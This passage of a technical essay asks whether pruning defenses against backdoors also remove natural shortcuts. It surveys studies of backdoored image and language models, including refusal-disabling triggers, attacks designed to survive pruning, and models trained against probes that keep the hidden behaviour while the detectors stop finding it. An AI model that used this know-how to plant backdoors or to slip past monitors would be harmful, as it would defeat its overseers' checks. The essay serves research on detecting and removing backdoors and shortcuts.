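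Suppose a layer has two units, and the score for "horse" is three times the activation of unit 1 plus the activation of unit 2, so the weights are w = (3, 1). The core feature raises both activations by 1, so its direction is (1, 1) and it adds 3 + 1 = 4 to the score. A shortcut raises the activation of unit 1 by 1 and lowers that of unit 2 by 1, so its direction is (1, −1) and it adds 3 − 1 = 2. The two directions are at right angles, although both units respond to both features.

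Pruning unit 1 cuts the core feature's contribution from 4 to 1 and flips the shortcut's from 2 to −1, so a copyright tag would count against "horse". Pruning unit 2 lowers the core feature's contribution to 3 and raises the shortcut's to 3. Soft pruning can do better by scaling unit 1 to a third and leaving unit 2 alone, which gives the shortcut 1 − 1 = 0 and the core feature 1 + 1 = 2. But this halves the core feature's contribution, and choosing the right factors requires knowing the shortcut's direction.

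Anyone who knows that direction can remove it without touching the rest, by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a·s / s·s)·s

This is called projecting out s. The shortcut's contribution becomes 0 and the core feature keeps its 4.

Now suppose the shortcut raises only unit 1, so its direction is (1, 0) and its contribution is 3. Projecting out this direction turns the core direction (1, 1) into (0, 1), which contributes only 1. Projection is the same operation as pruning unit 1 here, because the shortcut's direction lies along that unit's axis.

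| Treatment | Core feature, shortcut (1, −1) | Shortcut (1, −1) | Core feature, shortcut (1, 0) | Shortcut (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Prune unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prune unit 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Project out the shortcut | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In general, projection changes the core feature's contribution from w·c to

w·c − (c·s / s·s)·(w·s)

When the features push the score the same way and their directions overlap positively, the loss grows with the overlap and with how much the network relied on the shortcut. Retraining can make up for this loss. In the last example, raising the weight of unit 2 from 1 to 4 brings the core feature back to 4 and leaves the shortcut at 0. The change requires suitable training pictures and makes anything else that activates unit 2 count four times as much. Something similar may have happened with PruSC, where pruning improved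 worst-group accuracy only when fine-tuning followed.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use projection on real shortcuts. They train a linear classifier to tell activations with the shortcut from activations without it, take its weights as the shortcut's direction v (scaled to length 1), and insert a step that moves every picture to the same position along v:

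h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the list of activations, I − vvᵀ removes the part along v, and z is the average for pictures without the shortcut. The network needs no retraining. Anders and colleagues note that this rests on the strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to v. If a core feature overlaps with v, the step removes part of that feature too.

### Triggers that agree with the label

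Natural shortcuts may share more units with the task than ordinary triggers do. In dirty-label poisoning, a car with a red square is labeled "horse". Its wheels and windows count toward "car", so the network can fit the label only by letting the square outweigh them. A unit that responded to both wheels and squares would push the score in the wrong direction half the time. But in a horse photograph with a copyright tag, the legs and the tag both count toward "horse", so a unit that adds them together fits the label as well as two separate units would.

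Anders and colleagues use colored digits to illustrate how natural shortcuts differ from dirty-label triggers. As a natural shortcut, the color blue appears only on digits of one class, alongside the shapes that define that class. As a dirty-label trigger, it appears on digits of every other class and is the only feature they share with the target class. The researchers conclude that natural shortcuts influence the network less and are harder to detect. Clean-label poisoning is the type of planted backdoor most like a natural shortcut, because its added feature also appears on examples of the true class.

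*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) offers a test in spiking neural networks, which pass on brief pulses instead of continuous activations. These networks often process recordings from cameras that register each change in brightness as a separate event. The attack used only timing as the trigger. For example, it squeezed the events of some recordings into a short burst without changing the number of events at any pixel. The poisoned recordings all came from the target class. In five of six combinations of dataset and network, at least one such trigger succeeded every time.

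They then pruned the last spiking layer before the output, starting with the units that fired least on 2,000 clean recordings, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. Attack success didn't change in three of the six networks. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but the three training runs behind each figure varied so much that these drops are hard to distinguish from chance.

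Riaño and colleagues explain that a clean-label attacker never touches the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with units that already do normal work. This explanation is incomplete, because a dirty-label attacker who only poisons data doesn't touch the weights either, and *Fine-Pruning* found dormant trigger units in such networks. The order of training may also matter. Riaño and colleagues trained each network on clean recordings before introducing the trigger, so many units already had a use by then, whereas a natural shortcut is usually in the data from the start. They also didn't test the same pruning on a dirty-label attack, so their study can't show how much the correct labels contributed.

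Another of its results suggests how the trigger and the task shared units. In the convolutional network for handwritten digits, where pruning quiet units achieved nothing, the researchers also found the direction along which the same layer's firing rates varied most within the target class. Position along this direction separated poisoned recordings from clean ones almost perfectly. This is what one would expect if the trigger and the task used separate directions over the same units, although a few trigger units that also fire on clean recordings could produce the same result.

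Xu, Koffas and colleagues included two clean-label attacks in their comparison of pruning defenses. One is the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which distorts the pictures before adding the trigger. The other, Narcissus, uses a faint pattern optimized to resemble features of the target class. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time before any defense. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after pruning.

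| Attack | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 93.6 | 24.4 | 0.4 | 33.6 |
| Narcissus | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |

Fine-Pruning failed against both attacks, as expected if the trigger and the task share units. But pruning by channel Lipschitzness almost completely removed the label-consistent attack, while lowering clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Correct labels alone therefore don't make a backdoor hard to prune. The label-consistent attack's success rate averaged 38% across the four defenses, only slightly above the 34% for BadNets, which uses false labels.

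The distortion may account for the difference, because it makes the model rely mostly on the trigger to predict the class, much as in dirty-label poisoning. The Narcissus trigger resembles the target class, so its direction probably overlaps with the core features. A copyright tag is somewhere in between, because the horses it appears on are undistorted but the tag doesn't look like a horse.

*CBV* (2026) also combines correct labels with an optimized pattern, in a clean-label attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Pruning up to 10% of the units did not affect the attack, but performance on clean inputs began to fall. However, the paper describes its pruning as removing units with large weights, a different rule from *Fine-Pruning*'s.

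A pruning defense can also fail because it picks the wrong units, even if the right ones are easy to separate from the task. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested this by using the real trigger to choose which units to prune. They ranked units by trigger-activated change (TAC), the measured response to the trigger, and removed those above a cut-off. For each of ten attacks, some cut-off removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. Iwahana and colleagues note that even recent methods that use only clean data find a limited share of the high-TAC units. Many pruning defenses therefore fail because they don't find the right units. This is encouraging for someone who can insert the suspected shortcut, though Xu, Koffas and colleagues could also see the attack success rate at every cut-off.

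### Backdoors in language models

Researchers can use language models to compare backdoors with different effects. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They reasoned that a backdoor, which a model learns from a narrow set of examples, would occupy a small part of the network, while general ability would be spread redundantly over many parts. They therefore expected pruning to destroy the backdoor first.

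They removed up to 90% of the network in several ways, such as cutting out attention heads, which combine information from different words, or parts of the feed-forward layers between attention layers. These components are larger than the units discussed so far. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

One kind of backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads lowered its average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward components lowered it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. A second kind, a sentiment backdoor, made the answers strongly negative. The same amount of pruning lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score fell from 58% to about 44%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor sits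 in a fairly small part of the network and that the sentiment backdoor is at least as spread out as general ability.

The contrast is real but smaller than this suggests. The refusal backdoor lost 52% to 67% of its success rate, and the sentiment backdoor lost 43%. General ability, measured by the part of the MMLU score above guessing, fell by about 42% in both cases. A damaged model may also fail to produce a harmful answer because it writes less coherently, which would lower the refusal backdoor's success rate without removing the backdoor.

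At 90% pruning, the sentiment backdoor's measured success rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The backdoor may outlast everything else in the network, or the separate language model that judged the answers may have classified garbled text as negative. Comparing these rates with the rates for prompts without the trigger would distinguish between the two explanations.

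ToxScreen also describes models that learned to stop refusing when a prompt mentioned phrases such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". In one of them, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked as triggers, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither name was part of the attack. The model had apparently tied the backdoor to its existing concept of prominent American politicians. Pruning everything that responds to the trigger would remove that concept too. Natural shortcuts often consist of ordinary things like grass, water or makeup, so a network may well tie them to existing concepts in the same way.

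Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, studied triggers made of ordinary language. They used BERT, an older language model, to classify film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative. One trigger was an uncommon sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other was the style of the Bible or of poetry. They compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune, and fine-tuned the models on clean data.

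The table shows how often the model classified negative sentences containing the trigger as positive. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% in all these cases.

| Treatment | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning alone, with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Pruning by gradient | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |

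The best pruning method for each trigger beat ordinary fine-tuning by 7 to 10 points, but letting the weights change faster during fine-tuning did nearly as well. No pruning method was best for both triggers, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know which method to choose. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure which heads the triggers used, so shared heads are only one possible explanation, though a plausible one, because a model needs sentence structure to understand a review.

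### Removing directions instead of units

If two features have separate directions, the obvious remedy is to prune directions instead of units. The right directions are hard to find, especially when the shortcut is unknown.

Linhardt and colleagues do this with principal component analysis (PCA). Given the activations on the user's pictures, PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. For each direction U_k, the method computes how far a picture's activations a lie from their average ā, and scales this distance down:

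h_k = U_k·(a − ā), then h_k is multiplied by c_k = E[h_k²] / (E[h_k²] + λ)

The method then converts the result back into activations of the original units. The formula is the same as for pruning single units by exposure minimization, with directions in place of units. A direction that the user's pictures hardly use loses most of its effect, even if every unit in the layer is active.

In the two-unit example, suppose the core feature is present in half the user's pictures and raises both units from 0 to 2, and none of the pictures contains the shortcut. With λ = 1, pruning single units keeps two thirds of each unit's output, because E[a²] is 2 for both. The core feature's contribution falls from 4 to 2.67 and that of the shortcut (1, −1) falls from 2 to 1.33, so the network relies on the shortcut as much as before relative to the core feature. Pruning PCA directions instead removes the shortcut's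 contribution. The activations on the user's pictures vary only along (1, 1), so this direction keeps two thirds of its effect and (1, −1) keeps none, which leaves the core feature contributing 2.67 and the shortcut 0.

PCA protects the core feature but removes only part of the shortcut, because the two overlap. The shortcut (1, 0) is half (1, 1) and half (1, −1). PCA removes the second half and keeps two thirds of the first, so the shortcut's contribution falls from 3 to 1.33. Projecting out the shortcut's exact direction removed all of it, but also removed most of the core feature.

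In Linhardt and colleagues' experiments on the digit 8, the PCA version kept accuracy high for all four shortcuts, including the three for which pruning single units had failed. On the skin lesions, it was the only method to raise accuracy on pictures with added patches by more than 10 percentage points, and it did so without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. For the movie reviews ending in "But that's just my unrefined opinion", it raised accuracy from 50% to 88.8%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.4% to 90.1%.

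In the movie reviews, the shortcut seems to have grown out of a core feature, yet most of its effect could be removed with little loss of performance. A shortcut can evidently share something with a core feature and still have a mostly separate direction. Linhardt and colleagues still name entanglement as one of the main reasons their method usually leaves some response to the shortcut. They suggest methods that look for independent components instead of directions of greatest variation. The PCA version still needs pictures without the shortcut, since a tag that often appears in the user's pictures would produce variation of its own.

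A related method works on the weights instead of the activations. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. Developers often adapt such a model by fine-tuning only the adapter, a small part that passes information from the image network to the language model. For both a backdoored model and a model fine-tuned on clean data, the researchers subtracted the original adapter weights from the fine-tuned ones and found the five main directions of the change.

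For six attacks, most directions in the backdoored and clean models were less than 30° apart, but one direction in the backdoored model was more than 70° from any in the clean one. Removing that direction lowered attack success to about zero. Keeping only that direction and discarding the rest of the change also produced a weak attack. So the backdoor had a nearly separate direction but depended on the others to work, which a search for "backdoor units" would miss.

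The older pruning defenses (Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and channel Lipschitzness pruning) each left at least 93% of the weight change along the direction, measured by its squared size. Removing the direction itself left at most 17%.

A defender has no clean fine-tuned model to compare with, but can make a rough one by fine-tuning the original weights for a few steps on a small clean sample. After two steps, comparing with the rough model gave nearly the same direction as comparing with a fully trained clean model. The method could transfer to a shortcut learned during fine-tuning if the user has the original weights and data without the shortcut. If the clean sample also contains the shortcut, both models may learn it, in which case comparing them won't reveal it. A shortcut already in the original model isn't part of the weight change.

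Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, use sparse autoencoders, which look for many more directions than a layer has units. A sparse autoencoder learns to approximate each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

The d's are the directions, b is a constant, and most of the h's are zero for any one input. The directions don't have to be at right angles, so in principle they can describe overlapping features more accurately than PCA can.

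One study examined language models with a harmless backdoor. Three made-up Latin words cause the model to continue an English text in French, and three others cause it to continue in German. Earlier work on the same models found that these triggers redirect the components the models already use to produce French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the French trigger's signal passes through a bottleneck at the trigger's last position. Disrupting the whole bottleneck can stop the trigger, but it can also damage normal abilities.

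Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller targets by selecting directions that were active after the trigger but not in ordinary text or normal translation requests. This helps exclude directions for French in general. Removing these directions from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3% and the share of German continuations from 92% to zero. These figures are for prompts with the trigger, so they don't show how well the edited models could still translate.

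Many directions that detected the trigger had no influence on the behavior. One direction in an attention layer identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing directions in that layer didn't reduce the French continuations. In the two-unit example, this would be a unit that responds strongly to the shortcut but has a weight near zero. TAC measures only a unit's response, so it can't show whether the unit affects the prediction. Someone who ranks units by their response to a copyright tag should also remove each candidate and check whether the tag still changes the prediction.

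The autoencoders that gave the strongest results were trained on text where triggers were common, appearing in about 1% of examples. Antoun and colleagues also trained some on text without triggers, which is closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know the shortcut. In one middle layer, these autoencoders found directions that could switch the model to French or German, but the autoencoders' approximation alone suppressed most of the trigger's effect, so removing directions there showed little. In a later layer, removing the selected directions lowered French continuations from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%. The researchers still needed prompts with the trigger to choose which directions to remove.

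## What attacks designed to survive pruning prove

Wherever a trigger and the task shared units in the cases so far, the sharing was a by-product of training. An attacker who expects the defender to prune can also cause this sharing deliberately. Liu and colleagues described one such attack in *Fine-Pruning*, and later attacks have gone further. These attacks don't involve natural shortcuts such as copyright tags or backgrounds, so it isn't obvious what their success shows about those shortcuts.

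### The pruning-aware attack

Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack makes clean and triggered inputs activate the same units in a network. In the last convolutional layer of their face recognition network, about 84% of the units stayed dormant on both kinds of input. In the same layer, the speech network used about 15% of its units for both kinds of input, and the traffic sign network used about 3%.

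One unit can respond to both clean inputs and a trigger because a ReLU can output any number from zero upward, and the network can recognize the trigger by how strong the response is. Suppose the five-unit layer from the horse-and-car example has no unit B, and unit D outputs 6.0 instead of 1.6 for a car with a red square. The total for that car is then 6.0 − 1.0 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the classifier labels it a horse. Unit D's average on clean pictures is still 1.2, which does not reveal the trigger. Liu and colleagues add that a trigger could work by suppressing units that clean inputs activate.

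In an ordinary backdoored network, pruning the most dormant units first removes the idle units and then the trigger's units. When the backdoor is designed to survive pruning, the units removed after the idle ones are ones the clean task needs. For face recognition, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor failed. For speech, pruning cut the ordinary backdoor's success rate to 13% with a 4% loss of clean accuracy, but the same result against the resistant backdoor came with a 55% loss. For traffic signs, clean accuracy fell while the attack kept working.

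A customer who measured only clean accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. Clean accuracy was 97.4% for faces and 98.8% for speech, both within half a point of the ordinary backdoored networks. For traffic signs it was 82.0%, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary backdoored network.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) spread a backdoor over many units. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor still succeeded 85% to 99.7% of the time against all four pruning defenses they tested. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) report an attack for which neuron-pruning defenses identified no units to remove at any threshold.

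### Why fine-tuning can reach shared units

Fine-tuning, which trains the network a little further on clean data, has the opposite weakness to pruning. Clean inputs don't activate the units of an ordinary backdoor, so pruning by dormancy removes them. Fine-tuning hardly changes these units' outgoing weights because the units are inactive, and a ReLU that outputs zero also blocks changes to their incoming weights. In a pruning-aware network, clean inputs activate the trigger's units, so fine-tuning can change their weights, but pruning can't pick them out.

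The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, that Liu and colleagues measured after fine-tuning alone and after fine-pruning, their combination of pruning and fine-tuning.

| Network | Ordinary backdoor: no defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Pruning-aware backdoor: no defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
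| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The traffic sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning barely reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate but halved that of the pruning-aware one. The face and speech results fit less well. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor, even though it should have had little effect on that backdoor's units, and it was slightly less effective against the pruning-aware speech backdoor than against the ordinary one. Pruning idle units before fine-tuning should also make little difference to a pruning-aware backdoor, yet for speech it lowered the success rate from 52% to zero.

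Part of the problem may be that the explanation covers only why the weights can change. Clean data contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the network to ignore it, and whether the backdoor disappears depends on incidental changes to the network.

Liu and colleagues also treat the choice of defense as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus attack success. They report the payoffs for speech, and the same subtraction gives the payoffs for traffic signs.

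| Task and defense | Ordinary backdoor | Pruning-aware backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech, fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Traffic signs, fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Traffic signs, fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

Fine-pruning beats fine-tuning in both columns, so the defender should choose it whatever the attacker does. For faces, though, the two defenses differ by at most 0.001. Liu and colleagues say an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary backdoor. This is right for traffic signs, but in their table the pruning-aware attack works better for speech.

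No attacker decides whether a natural shortcut has units of its own, and the user doesn't know whether it does. A defense that does better in both cases is still the better choice, so this part of the game analysis also applies to natural shortcuts. The fine-tuning data are a bigger problem. A backdoor defender fine-tunes on pictures without the trigger, but if a user's horse photographs still carry copyright tags, fine-tuning doesn't penalize the network for using them.

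The same difference affects a stronger defense that Liu and colleagues suggest, adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, this amounts to training from scratch, which would remove a trigger if the data were clean. But a network retrained on the tagged photographs could learn the tag again.

### From planted triggers to natural shortcuts

A pruning criterion works only if the feature it targets has the property it measures, such as dormancy on clean pictures or unusually large weights. This is nearly true by definition, and it is an example of the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues found behind every backdoor defense.

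The pruning-aware attack produces a network with about the same clean accuracy and attack success as an ordinary backdoored network. But only the ordinary network has the mark, which is that the trigger's units lie dormant on clean data. So a network that labels tagged cars as horses doesn't necessarily contain units that stay silent until a tag appears.

Liu and colleagues showed unit sharing only for triggers with false labels, but natural shortcuts should be able to share units with the task too, because whether two features can share units doesn't depend on who put them in the data. If anything, a feature that agrees with the label is more likely to share units with the task.

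An attacker's success rate against pruning is almost no evidence of how often pruning will fail on natural shortcuts, where there is no attacker. Suppose ordinary training produced a network without the mark only once in a thousand times. An attacker who can steer training toward such networks might still succeed every time, while a user who trains one network in the usual way would almost never have the problem. The attacker's success rate would be the same if ordinary training produced such networks half the time.

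The ordinary training objective has no term that rewards a network for escaping a pruning criterion, so only experiments can show how often a network lacks the mark that the criterion detects. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested twelve earlier attacks against four pruning defenses. Each attack fell below 50% success under at least one defense, but no single defense achieved this for all twelve. These results suggest that triggers usually leave some mark, but that it varies from one attack to the next. The evidence for natural shortcuts is much thinner. Linhardt and colleagues compared four shortcuts in a small digit network, and pruning single units worked for only one.

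Different training methods can also produce models that behave alike but differ internally, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then applied four techniques for recovering a hidden behavior from a model's activations. In most cases, the quirk was substantially easier to recover from some models than from others. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to read than the rest.

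These techniques are not pruning criteria, and the researchers planted the quirks. But one comparison raises a concern about premise 3, that networks store natural shortcuts in the same way as triggers. Models that learned the quirk from their normal training data were often harder to interpret than models that learned it in a later step. Networks also learn natural shortcuts from their normal training data. If the same pattern holds for image classifiers, tests on planted features could make pruning criteria look better than they are.

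### If there is no attacker

Natural shortcuts, such as the water behind waterbirds, are not designed to defeat pruning defenses. This is a good reason to set aside the worst cases shown by adaptive attacks, though not necessarily the whole record. A backdoor defender has to plan for the most damaging network an attacker could supply, but someone whose network learned a shortcut by accident can plan for a typical one.

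But even without an attacker, any process that repeatedly changes networks to improve their score on a criterion, or discards those with poor scores, can favor networks in which the criterion no longer detects the feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about training. It avoids terms that suggest an intention to conceal, because training only makes whatever changes still lower the error.

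### Training against the criterion

Suppose a developer trains a network with a penalty on units that respond to a pasted copyright tag, equal to the sum of their squared changes in activation. A single unit that changes by 3.0 adds 9 to the penalty. Thirty units that each change by 0.1 add only 0.3, but if the next layer gives them all a weight of 1, their combined effect is still 3.0. Training could therefore cut the penalty by 97% and leave the shortcut as strong as before. Anyone who then searched for units that change by more than 0.5 would find none.

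This example is hypothetical, but experiments with other detectors have had similar results. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while a second classifier tried to predict the author's race from the network's activations. They also trained the network to make this classifier fail, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, where guessing gives 50%. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished network, reached 56%, compared with 64.5% for a network that hadn't been trained against a classifier. In another task, the figures were 63% and 71.5%. The training had therefore removed only some of the information, even though the first classifier did no better than guessing. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports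 the same problem in models that predict age.

The hidden information can also keep affecting behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes language models trained against probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as harmfulness in the activations. With fixed probes, the training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the model became safer and more honest, and linear probes could still detect the property, so training against a detector doesn't always stop the detector from working.

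Fel and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds is the closest to a natural shortcut. In their version, every waterbird in the training pictures had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They penalized the network for relying on the direction in its activations that encoded the background. When they kept this direction fixed, the network began encoding the background in a different direction that the penalty didn't cover. Worst-group accuracy still improved, and recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised it from about 85% to 95%.

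A score can also make a successful correction look like a failure. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) used pictures of digits with gray corner squares whose shade revealed the label. They penalized the network whenever one explanation method marked the squares as important. The share of the squares that this method marked fell from 23% to zero, but two other methods still marked 13% and 32%. Yet accuracy on test pictures with random squares rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, as high as for a network trained without the squares.

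There is good evidence that a probe or an explanation can stop being reliable once training has optimized against it. These experiments don't test whether the same is true of pruning criteria for natural shortcuts, though it is reasonable to expect so.

### Pruning and retraining in a loop

Few developers would deliberately train a network against a pruning criterion, but one might prune the suspicious units, retrain the network to recover its accuracy, measure again and repeat until no unit looks suspicious. This is risky because retraining can bring back what pruning removed. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) found that after pruning and retraining, concepts returned in other units, which then carried a mixture of old and new concepts.

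Fel and colleagues use a simple linear model to show how this can happen. After someone removes the shortcut's direction and training continues, the weights W_s that carry the shortcut x_s into the layer change at the rate

dW_s/dt = −(Pw) · E[δ·x_s]

Here w holds the weights from the layer to the output, and P removes the old shortcut direction, so Pw is the part of w that the output can still use. The error signal δ measures how the loss on each example changes with the output, and E[δ·x_s] measures how closely δ follows the shortcut.

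Because of the first factor, the shortcut returns along the direction that the output already depends on, which the core features also use. Retraining therefore pushes the network toward something like the overlap that the pruning-aware attack is designed to create.

The second factor determines whether the shortcut returns at all. If using the shortcut would no longer reduce the training error, E[δ·x_s] is zero and the shortcut doesn't return. Retraining on photographs without tags meets this condition because x_s is zero in every picture, but retraining on the original photographs may not. This may also help explain the success of PruSC, which emphasized pictures that didn't fit their cluster during fine-tuning.

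Fel and colleagues then simulated the loop in a small network, recomputing and removing the shortcut's direction at regular intervals. With 20 or more training steps between removals, the network had time to rebuild the shortcut. Each new removal also took out part of the core features, so accuracy fell to about 50%, although 65.2% was possible without the shortcut. Something similar happened when defenders pruned the pruning-aware face network.

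With ten steps or fewer between removals, a linear detector found almost no trace of the shortcut. But accuracy right after a removal was 80%, close to the 80.6% possible with the shortcut, so the network was still using it. The network had combined the shortcut with core features in a form that only a nonlinear detector could detect. A developer who stopped once the linear detector found nothing would have left the shortcut at nearly full strength.

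Fel and colleagues got a better result by waiting longer. They removed the direction once and let training continue, and the shortcut and the core features slowly separated again. A second removal at the end took away mostly the shortcut, leaving accuracy only slightly below the best possible without the shortcut.

This experiment is one run of a toy network, and it removes directions rather than units. The training data also rewarded the shortcut throughout. Updated probes gave better results in language models, which suggests that frequent updates don't always lead to a hidden code. It is still conjecture whether repeatedly pruning units would hide a copyright tag or a background in a full-sized image classifier.

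### Choosing among finished networks

A developer might instead train many networks and keep one that scores well on the criterion. This puts less pressure on the criterion, because no training step changes a network to improve its score. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example about tests for misaligned AI that applies equally to shortcuts.

Suppose 10% of trained networks are good, meaning they don't rely on the copyright tag, and a test passes 90% of the good networks and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 networks, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones pass, so a network that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer trains against the test instead of using it to select networks, the bad networks may only learn to pass it, and the chance could stay near 10%. How much selection helps depends on the quality of the test and the share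 of good networks. If only 1% are good, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a network that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

The essay admits that developers don't sample at random, since they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that training and validation measures aren't separate groups, because an ordinary training objective already correlates with much of what a developer might want to test.

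Selection alone can also favor models that only look good. *X-hacking* showed that ordinary tools for automated model building can find models whose explanations support a conclusion chosen in advance, even with limited computing power. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that a search for the least discriminatory model can select one that is fair on a particular dataset but not in the population where a company uses it.

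Neither work concerns pruning, but the language models with planted quirks suggest how the same thing could happen there. Szablewski and colleagues matched the models on how often they showed a quirk, so choosing the one with the fewest internal signs of it would yield a model that was harder to read but showed the quirk about as often as the others. If networks with the same shortcut vary as much on a pruning criterion, choosing the one with the best score could leave the shortcut just as strong. To check whether it had, the developer would need a measurement not used in making the choice.

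## How to tell whether a shortcut has been removed

A backdoor defender who doesn't know the trigger can use only clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. A user who has never noticed the copyright tags has the same problem, because they won't think to test the model by pasting one onto a picture.

### Stopping without the shortcut in hand

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. For exposure minimization, Linhardt and colleagues tried a range of pruning strengths and kept the strongest one that lowered accuracy on shortcut-free validation images by no more than a set percentage, which they call the slack. They used a slack of 5% in their main tests and recommend values between 1% and 5%.

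These invented figures for two backdoored networks show how little such a rule can guarantee.

| Units pruned | Clean accuracy of both networks | Attack success, network 1 | Attack success, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 60% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 75% | 93% | 10% | 97% |
| 80% | 91% | 4% | 96% |
| 85% | 84% | 3% | 40% |

With a slack of 1%, the user keeps the version with 60% of the units pruned, and both backdoors still work. With 4% or 5%, the user keeps the version with 80% pruned, which removes the backdoor from network 1 but not from network 2. The user sees only the second column, which is the same for both networks. Network 1 resembles the networks with ordinary backdoors that Liu and colleagues tested, and network 2 resembles their pruning-aware networks. In the ordinary ones, attack success fell sharply after a certain amount of pruning, so stopping slightly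 too early can leave almost the whole backdoor in place.

Linhardt and colleagues found that with no slack, the rule tends to choose pruning so weak that it changes almost nothing. With too much slack, accuracy falls on pictures with and without the shortcut, because the method has started to prune features that the task needs. Even 5% was too much for the digits and for telling cartons from envelopes. Retraining beat pruning on the envelope task, which the researchers attribute to the choice of pruning strength.

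Their method also has to divide the pruning among the layers. A single number α sets the average share of output that layer l of L may keep:

τ_l = 1 − (1 − α)·(l − 1)/(L − 1)

With five layers and α = 0.6, the limits are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the first layer can stay as it is and the last loses the most. But the skin patches and the gray frame were easiest to detect in early layers. A user could use all the slack on later layers and leave such a shortcut in place, which may be one reason why no setting fully removed the effect of the patches.

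The recommended range of 1% to 5% comes from experiments in which the researchers could add the shortcut and see what each setting did. It worked on a few datasets, but a user with a different network can't check whether it still applies. Someone who has found the shortcut can instead run an insertion test after each pruning step and stop when the effect is gone.

### Four different claims

Even then, "the shortcut is gone" can mean several things. A network can meet one of these claims and fail the others.

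| Claim | Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The known trigger or shortcut no longer works | Share of pictures from other classes that get its label when someone adds it | A network that never trained on it |
| Affected pictures get their correct label back | Accuracy on pictures with the feature added | The same pictures without it |
| The internal feature is gone | Change in activations when someone adds the feature; how fast the behavior returns after slight retraining | A network that never trained on it |
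| No other feature has taken its place | Loss of accuracy when each other suspected shortcut is misleading, alone and in combination | The network before pruning |

### The known shortcut no longer works

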